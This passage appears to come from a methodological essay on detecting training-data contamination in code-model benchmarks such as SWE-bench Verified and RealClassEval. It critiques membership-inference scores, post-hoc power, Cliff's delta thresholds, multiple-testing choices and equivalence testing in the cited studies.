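| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks from after its release | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 points |

Renaming had the largest effect. On its own, it lowered the scores of the three models tested on the full benchmark by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2. But renaming also removes useful information. In one example, Django's QuerySet became LedgerSuite, which would mislead a human programmer too.

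The 110 newer tasks are meant to rule out this explanation, since a confusing disguise should lower scores on them too. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% with or without the disguise, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve, but the sample is too small to be sure. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a quarter. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would lower its score by only about 4 points, which is within the margin of error of about ±7 points (assuming a correlation of 0.5 between results on the two versions).

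The number of steps the agent took is more informative. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more steps on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the newer tasks. Chen and colleagues break down the extra steps for two models, and for both, more than 80% of those steps were spent exploring the project. The agents seem to be familiar with the benchmark's projects and to lose that advantage when the names change.

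An agent may know Django's structure from seeing its code many times without having seen the fix for a particular bug, so knowing the structure is not necessarily contamination. The disguise removes both kinds of knowledge, while a comparison of older and newer bugs in one project mainly tests for knowledge of the fix.

### Removing tasks whose fixes were available

*BenchChecker* first tests whether the model has seen a project at all. It picks words that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the preceding code, then counts how often the model produces them exactly. If the model does so more often than expected for an unseen project, the project was probably in the training data. The second step splits SWE-bench Verified by whether each fix or equivalent code was still in the project at the training cutoff.

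The full method worked well on three models with public training data. For StarCoder2, it flagged 98% of the SWE-bench Verified fixes that were in the training data and 9% of those that were not. But all the closed models tested positive for every project in SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several languages. For these models, the labels therefore depend only on the cutoff date and the project's history, so they show which fixes were available to their developers but not whether the models remember them.

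The paper's most prominent result is that removing the flagged tasks lowers the ten best systems' scores on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20%. SWE-bench Verified has 42 medium-difficulty tasks, which take a developer one to four hours each. The best system solved 19 of the 42, and 9 of the 25 that remained without the flagged tasks. At its original rate it would have solved 11 of the 25, so the 20% drop amounts to about two tasks.

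The drops are larger on the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. The best system, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 25 of the 70 flagged tasks (36%) and 12 of the other 58 (21%). Some of this difference comes from difficulty, because the unflagged group has a larger share of hard tasks, and none of the ten best systems solved any of those. Without the hard tasks, the rates are 46% and 32%, a gap of about 15 points with a margin of error of ±20 points.

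### OpenAI's decision on SWE-bench Verified

In 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, it cited concerns about contamination. Song reports that OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and attributed 59.4% of the failures, or about 82, to flaws in the tests. Some tests accepted only one implementation of the fix, or checked behaviour that the bug report did not mention.

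Contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, but the two problems also interact. If a test requires a detail that isn't in the issue report, a model that has memorized the official fix is more likely to pass than one that works out a correct fix for itself. In a comparison by date, if flawed tests are more common among the older tasks, they make those tasks harder and can hide a benefit from exposure.

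Raghavendra and colleagues report that Anthropic checked SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for problems showing signs of memorisation, and left those problems out of Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores. This removes some contamination, but may also remove easy problems with one natural solution, because a model can reproduce their official fixes without having seen them.

### Scores based on the model's probabilities

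Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data, so many researchers use these probabilities to guess whether a model trained on a particular text. This technique is called membership inference. The simplest method uses the average probability. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely pieces of the text, on the theory that a text the model has seen will contain few very improbable ones.

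The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To calculate it, researchers need texts they know the model did or did not see in training, and many take the unseen ones from after the model's cutoff.

Old and new texts also differ in ways other than whether the model was trained on them. Suppose 60% of newer files mention a library version released after the cutoff, and 5% of older files contain the same names by coincidence. A program that searches for those names, without using the model at all, would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.78. A language model would also give the newer files lower probabilities because the names are unfamiliar, even if it had never seen any of the older files. Its score would then reflect when the text was written,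 not whether the text was in the training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das et al., 2024) reports that "blind" methods, which don't consult the model, did better than the published tests.

*BenchChecker*'s results fit this explanation. *BenchChecker* used Min-K% to separate SWE-bench Verified's projects, which StarCoder2 had trained on, from projects created after the model's cutoff, with an AUC of 0.81. When the same method was used to separate fixes that were in the training data from fixes that were not, all from the same older projects, the AUC fell to 0.51, no better than guessing. The amount of text could also explain the drop, because a fix may change a single line, which gives the method far less text than a whole project.

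Drift can also push such scores in the wrong direction, as it did when StarCoder predicted unseen functions from 2023 better than older ones.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a different score, CoDeC. They measure the average log-probability the model assigns to each item in a dataset, with and without another item from the same dataset placed before it as an example. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the example usually helps the model predict the item. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with recall. The score is the percentage of items whose average log-probability falls when the example is added.

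CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. But the unseen datasets all date from after the models' cutoffs, and they include different kinds of text, such as news and recent benchmarks, so this comparison alone cannot show that CoDeC detects exposure.

A second experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on dates. The researchers fine-tuned four models on various datasets and calculated their scores before and after. Every score rose above 90%. The models were scored on the same dataset both times, so the increase must have come from the fine-tuning.

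But after fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the model's CoDeC score also rose to a high level on the rest of MMLU, which the model had not seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a type of text but cannot show that particular items were in the training data. A model trained on thousands of Codeforces problems might get a high CoDeC score on next month's contest. If older and newer problems from the same site both get high scores, the model may still not have seen the newer ones.

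Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models and found that, on widely used benchmarks, most scored well below the level that suggests contamination. The largest models generally had very low scores, which the researchers see as a sign that these models generalise better. The low scores could also mean that an extra example disturbs a large model less, even if it has seen the data. CoDeC requires the model's probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

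### Reconciling recall with small gaps

Researchers have tested whether prior exposure to code helps StarCoder or its base version, using code dates, searches of the training data, and samples known to be in that data. Their results appear to conflict. Cao and colleagues found no sign that exposure helped StarCoder complete GitHub functions. Riddell and colleagues found a 37-point advantage on MBPP problems with matches in the training data, and Yang and colleagues found an advantage of 1 to 2.5 BLEU points for generating code from paired samples.

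These differences are plausible if the benefit depends on what was in the model's training data and how often it appeared. People copy popular exercises far more often than ordinary GitHub functions, and often include their descriptions. A benefit as small as the one Yang and colleagues measured would be too small to detect in Cao and colleagues' study, where the margin of error for a single model is ±7 points. Finding no gap on ordinary GitHub functions is therefore poor evidence that a popular benchmark is uncontaminated.

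Models recall details of many SWE-bench fixes, but recalling a fix raises a score only if the model would otherwise have failed the task. This is consistent with the small gaps in *BenchChecker*'s split, which are about 5 points for Claude 4 and 6 for GPT-5 once difficulty is taken into account. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 18% of the tasks well enough to pass them all, and would have solved 70% of those tasks anyway. Memory then adds 0.18 × 0.30, or 5.4 points, to its score. Detecting a gap of that size by splitting tasks by date would take about 1,100 tasks in each half, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains in total.

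## How small or absent gaps are misread

A study that is too small to detect a modest gap will usually find no significant difference, so that result is weak evidence that a model does equally well on old and new code. Rahman and colleagues compared models on RealClassEval's 200 older and 200 newer Python classes and reported "nearly identical performance on seen and unseen real-world data", but their intervals allow for large differences.

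GPT-5's gap was −4.2 points (it did better on the newer classes), with a 95% interval from −12.3 to 3.6. That interval is compatible with no gap, a 3-point advantage on older code, or a 12-point advantage on newer code. The intervals for the other six models are about as wide (roughly ±8 points). The standard errors average 4.3 points, so the smallest gap the study could reliably detect is about 12 points. If a model's true gap were 5 points, the study would have had only a 21% chance of finding it significant, so a non-significant result was likely whether or not such a gap existed.

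Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. When Rahman and colleagues compare the size and complexity of the older and newer classes, they acknowledge that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence. In the next paragraph, however, they refer to the "statistical equivalence" of the two halves.

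### Power calculated after the study

Rahman and colleagues report statistical power of 0.974 to 0.983 across the seven models, "ensuring reliable detection of differences". They also list "limited statistical power to detect small-to-medium effects with 200 samples" as a limitation. Both statements can be true, because power depends on the size of the effect, but the researchers don't say what effect size the reported power refers to.

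Judging by the published intervals, with a standard error of 4.3 points, a power of 0.98 corresponds to a true gap of about 17 points, almost twice the largest gap in the study. The power to detect the gaps that Rahman and colleagues observed would range from about 0.06 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS, and the power to detect the differences of about 50 points between synthetic and real classes would be practically 1, so the reported figure fits neither. It is therefore no reason to think that the study would have found a gap of 5 or 10 points.

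Using the observed gaps would not have helped. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that power calculated from the observed effect is just another way of writing the p-value. If z is the size of the observed gap divided by its standard error, then

observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The p-value also depends only on z, so each determines the other. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value always gives less.

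Rahman and colleagues make this mistake when they test whether adding similar code to the prompt helps. Five of the seven models improved significantly when the documentation was incomplete, and they cite power of 0.634 to 0.838 for the observed effects as "validating that these are genuine improvements rather than false positives". But this power is a function of the p-value, so a false positive with the same p-value would have the same power. For example, Codestral's adjusted p-value of 0.030 implies an unadjusted one of about 0.021, which corresponds to a power of 0.63, matching the bottom of their range.

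Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the smallest detectable gap as an upper limit on the true gap. Codestral's smallest detectable gap is 12.9 points, but its interval extends to 13.7. The data therefore do not exclude a true gap of 13 points, even though a gap that large would have been significant about 80% of the time. The smallest detectable gap is useful for planning a study or judging its design, but once the results are in, the plausible gaps are those inside the interval.

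Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cautions that not every power calculation made after data collection is invalid. The 21% figure above is valid because it assumes a 5-point gap that wasn't taken from the results. It describes the study's design and would be useful to anyone considering running new models on the same 400 classes, but it adds nothing to what the interval shows about GPT-5's true gap.

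### What "negligible" means

GPT-OSS scored 9 points higher on the newer classes, and this was the only significant gap of the seven. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless classify it as negligible, because its Cliff's delta is −0.125. Cliff's delta compares every older class with every newer one:

δ = (pairs where the older class scores higher − pairs where the newer class scores higher) / all pairs.

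Delta runs from −1 to 1 and depends on which class in each pair came out ahead, not by how much. RealClassEval has 40,000 pairs (200 × 200), so a delta of −0.125 means that the newer class came out ahead in 5,000 more pairs than the older class.

Rahman and colleagues call a delta below 0.147 negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium and anything else large. *(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects* (2018) attributes these thresholds to Romano and colleagues. They match the proportions of non-overlap between two normal curves whose means are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations apart, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled small, medium and large. These general conventions are not based on what a difference in pass rate means for programmers.

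When each problem is simply a pass or a fail, Cliff's delta equals the gap in pass rates. If every older problem is paired with every newer one, only the older problem is solved in a share p_old(1 − p_new) of pairs, and only the newer one in a share p_new(1 − p_old). The difference between these shares is p_old − p_new. Since deltas below 0.147 are classed as "negligible", so is any gap below 14.7 points. In *BenchChecker*'s split of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 solved 25.8% of the tasks whose fixes were still in the code and 12.9% of the others. The second rate is half the first, but the delta of 0.129 would still count as "negligible".

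RealClassEval gives partial scores, so delta and the gap differ there, but GPT-OSS's 9-point gap is still large. It equals the difference between the models' highest and lowest average scores on real classes (33.6% and 24.6%).

Rahman and colleagues treat smaller effects as important even though these also count as negligible. The five significant improvements from adding similar code are 4 to 7 points, with deltas of 0.049 to 0.078, well inside the negligible band. They argue that these improvements have practical value. That is reasonable, but then a 9-point gap between older and newer code should be treated the same way.

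*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the absolute effect in natural units first, which for a comparison by date is the gap in percentage points with its interval. According to *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017), practical significance depends on the practitioner's perspective and field as well as on effect size. A 3-point gap may not matter to someone choosing a programming assistant, but it could matter a lot on a leaderboard where the top models are 1 point apart.

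### How the set of tests changes the p-value

Rahman and colleagues correct for running many tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the k-th of m p-values by m/k. If a p-value later in the ranking has a smaller adjusted value, the earlier one takes that adjusted value too.

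The p-values are adjusted across 21 tests, because each of the seven models has three comparisons: synthetic with older, synthetic with newer, and older with newer. The 14 comparisons with synthetic classes have adjusted p-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ or less, so GPT-OSS's older-with-newer comparison ranks fifteenth. The adjustment multiplies its p-value by 21/15, so the adjusted value of 0.019 implies an unadjusted value of about 0.0134.

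If the correction covered only the seven date comparisons, GPT-OSS would rank first and its p-value would be multiplied by 7, giving about 0.09. Including the 14 obvious results makes the test more lenient, because one false positive among 15 discoveries is a small share. But knowing that synthetic classes are easier doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether any model has a gap between older and newer code. For that reader, the seven date comparisons are the natural set, and none of them is significant with that correction.

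In the experiment with similar code, Rahman and colleagues also ran 21 tests, but corrected them in three sets of seven instead of all together. Each set covered one level of documentation, which they say answers a different question. This is defensible, but correcting all 21 together would raise the smallest adjusted p-value to about 0.057, and none of the five improvements would be significant. Combining the tests in one experiment and separating them in the other each increased the number of significant results. Choosing the sets before seeing any p-values would remove the suspicion that the results influenced the choice.

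### Seven models are not seven replications

Six of the seven models did better on the newer classes, but this could be due to chance. If there were no true gap and the models' results were independent, at least six of the seven would agree in direction 12.5% of the time. The results are not independent, however, because all seven models attempted the same 400 classes.

With the correlation of 0.5 that Wang found typical for pairs of models, such agreement is much less surprising. Even with no true gap, the number of models that do better on the newer code is then equally likely to be anything from zero to seven. Four of these eight outcomes (zero, one, six and seven) have at least six models on the same side, so such agreement would occur half the time.

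Testing more models would barely reduce the gap's margin of error, which is about ±6.4 points averaged over seven models and would still be ±6.0 with an unlimited number. Reducing it further requires new classes. Rahman and colleagues cite consistency across models as evidence that the small effects of documentation and retrieved code are genuine. Consistency can show that a result doesn't depend on one unusual model, but another set of 400 classes might still produce a different result.

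### Choices made after seeing the results

Choosing the cutoff after seeing the scores can create a gap by chance. Suppose a study covers two years of equally difficult problems, none of which the model has seen. There are 17 month boundaries that leave at least four months on each side. If the researchers try them all and report the one with the largest gap relative to its standard error, they will find a significant gap in either direction roughly 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

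A researcher can end up choosing the cutoff date that produces a gap without intending to mislead. A model may have a stated cutoff, a release date and a cutoff estimated from its behaviour, all several months apart. A researcher who finds no gap at the first date has good reasons to try the second, but would probably have stopped if the expected gap had appeared at the first.

Choosing a subset has the same effect. If there is no gap in any of ten separate groups of problems, such as ten programming topics, the chance that at least one group shows a significant gap at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The choice of scoring method can also change the result. Rahman and colleagues report that Llama 4 Maverick's gap on RealClassEval is −4.6 points when each class counts equally and 0.9 points when each test does.

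The simplest protection is to write down the cutoff, the subsets and the scoring method before running the models. Researchers who have already searched for a cutoff can repeat the whole search thousands of times, randomly shuffling the problems' dates each time. If the shuffled data often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence. Researchers can also test the chosen cutoff on problems they didn't use in the search.

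### A small gap taken as proof of reasoning

A study of version control shows how easily researchers can read too much into a small gap. Programmers sometimes save several unrelated changes in one commit, which makes the project's history harder to follow. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents ColaUntangle, a system that separates such changes. Three DeepSeek-V3 agents propose and discuss how to group the changes, and the system's score is the share of changed statements it puts in the right group.

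To check for memorisation, Hou and colleagues collected 300 tangled commits created after DeepSeek-V3's release in December 2024. They tested ColaUntangle and a single DeepSeek-V3 model on them.

| Method and language | Original commits | Newer commits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, C# | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| ColaUntangle, C# | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| Single model, Java | 59% | 55% | 4 points |
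| ColaUntangle, Java | 69% | 66% | 3 points |

All four gaps are in the direction that contamination would produce, and Hou and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They still conclude that these results "confirm" that ColaUntangle's performance "stems from its reasoning capabilities rather than memorization".

The published figures put an upper limit on the margin of error. Scores between 0% and 100% that average 70% can't have a standard deviation above 46 points. If the newer commits are divided equally between the two languages, the margin for each gap is at most about ±8 points, and probably smaller because many commits will get partial scores. At its widest, the interval for ColaUntangle on C# would run from about −6 to 10 points, so the data could be compatible with no benefit from exposure or with a substantial one.

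Hou and colleagues also asked the model to reproduce the commit histories word for word, and it failed. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model could have memorised the purpose of a change without being able to reproduce its text.

The results do support a narrower claim. ColaUntangle beat the single model by 12 points on the original C# commits and by 13 on the newer ones, and by 10 and 11 points on Java. Both methods use DeepSeek-V3, so exposure should help both, and the discussion between ColaUntangle's agents seems to help on unseen commits too. ColaUntangle scored 22 points higher than the best earlier method on C# and 31 points higher on Java. Even a 10-point benefit from contamination would not explain leads of that size. So whether a possible gap of 10 points is small depends on what the researchers want to show.

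### Fixing a margin in advance

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero unless researchers measure the whole population. They can, however, use an equivalence test to check whether the difference is smaller than a margin they consider unimportant. They assume the difference is at least as large as the margin, then look for evidence against that assumption.

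The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test checks whether the gap is above −5 and the other whether it is below 5. If both are significant at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the gap lies between −5 and 5. As Hoenig and Heisey explain, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval falls entirely within those limits. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

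GPT-5's 95% interval of −12.3 to 3.6 implies a standard error of 4.1 points and a 90% interval of about −10.9 to 2.5. The upper end is below 5, so the data rule out an advantage of 5 points or more on older code (p ≈ 0.01). The lower end is well below −5, so they don't rule out an advantage that large on newer code (p ≈ 0.42). The test therefore fails, and the study does not show that GPT-5 does equally well on both halves.

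The table gives the same calculation for every model. The last column is the smallest margin at which the model would pass.

| Model | 90% interval for the gap | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | −3.0 to 12.1 | 12.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.3 to 6.0 | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −13.0 to 0.5 | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5 | −10.9 to 2.5 | 10.9 points |
| GPT-OSS | −16.2 to −1.9 | 16.2 points |
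| Llama 4 Maverick | −11.6 to 2.4 | 11.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | −13.3 to 1.2 | 13.3 points |

No model could have passed the equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With a standard error of 4.3, the 90% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the observed gap, so even a gap of zero would fail. For a researcher concerned only about contamination, the upper end of the interval matters more, because exposure should help on older code. For five of the seven models, the interval excludes an advantage of 5 points or more on older code. That is more informative than "not significant", although drift could still hide a benefit from exposure.

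The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points when comparing eight models that it treats as one group, because the gap between them and a separate "high-fidelity" group is 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, uses 10 points to match the tolerance of its difficulty levels. Four models showed a statistically significant difference between the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points and all four passed the equivalence test. A real gap can therefore be too small to matter for a given purpose.

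A 10-point margin would be too wide for RealClassEval because it would exceed the whole range of the models' scores. About 5 points would be more sensible, but the researchers would need to choose the margin before testing the models. Someone who had already seen GPT-5's result could choose 11 points and declare the two halves equivalent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest margin that the data support, as in the table above, and leaving readers to judge whether it is small enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) goes further with a preregistered plan that rules out interpreting a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

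Some researchers instead infer equivalence when a result is non-significant and the study had high power. Hoenig and Heisey show that this rule makes equivalence harder to infer as studies become more precise, because the observed gap has to be closer to zero to remain non-significant. With 5,000 classes in each half, a gap of 2 points on RealClassEval would be significant, so researchers using the rule would reject equivalence, even though the 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.7 points would be well inside a 5-point margin.

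Showing equivalence takes a large sample. If the true gap is zero and scores vary as much as they do on RealClassEval, a study needs about 1,270 classes per half for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Rahman and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks have at least 1,000 per half, which would give the same chance with a margin of about 5.6 points.

### Including both classes and models in the analysis

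A regression can combine all seven models without treating them as seven separate studies. A simple version is

score = a + g × older + m_j + h_j × older + c_i + error,

where i is the class, j is the model, and "older" is 1 for the older half and 0 for the newer half. The average gap is g. The term m_j allows some models to be better than others, and h_j allows each model's gap to differ from the average. The term c_i allows some classes to be harder than others for every model, which accounts for the correlation between models' results.

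Leaving out the class term would make the result look much more certain than it is. The seven gaps average −3.8 points. If all 2,800 scores were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the p-value about 0.02, which would look like good evidence that models do better on newer code. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the standard error is about 3.3 points and the p-value about 0.24. Rahman and colleagues' regression, which they use to explain why real classes are harder than synthetic ones, has a term for each model but not for each class, so its p-values are probably too small, including the 0.006 for lines of code.

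Researchers can also resample the classes instead of running a regression. They draw 200 older and 200 newer classes at random, allowing repeats, and keep all seven models' scores for each class they draw. They then calculate the average gap and repeat the process at least a thousand times. The spread of these gaps gives an interval that reflects the correlation, so researchers don't have to assume its value.

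With the assumed correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval for the average gap on RealClassEval is about −9 to 1.5 points. This result fails an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, but it rules out an average advantage of more than about 1.5 points on older code. That limit applies when every class counts equally and would be higher if every test counted equally.
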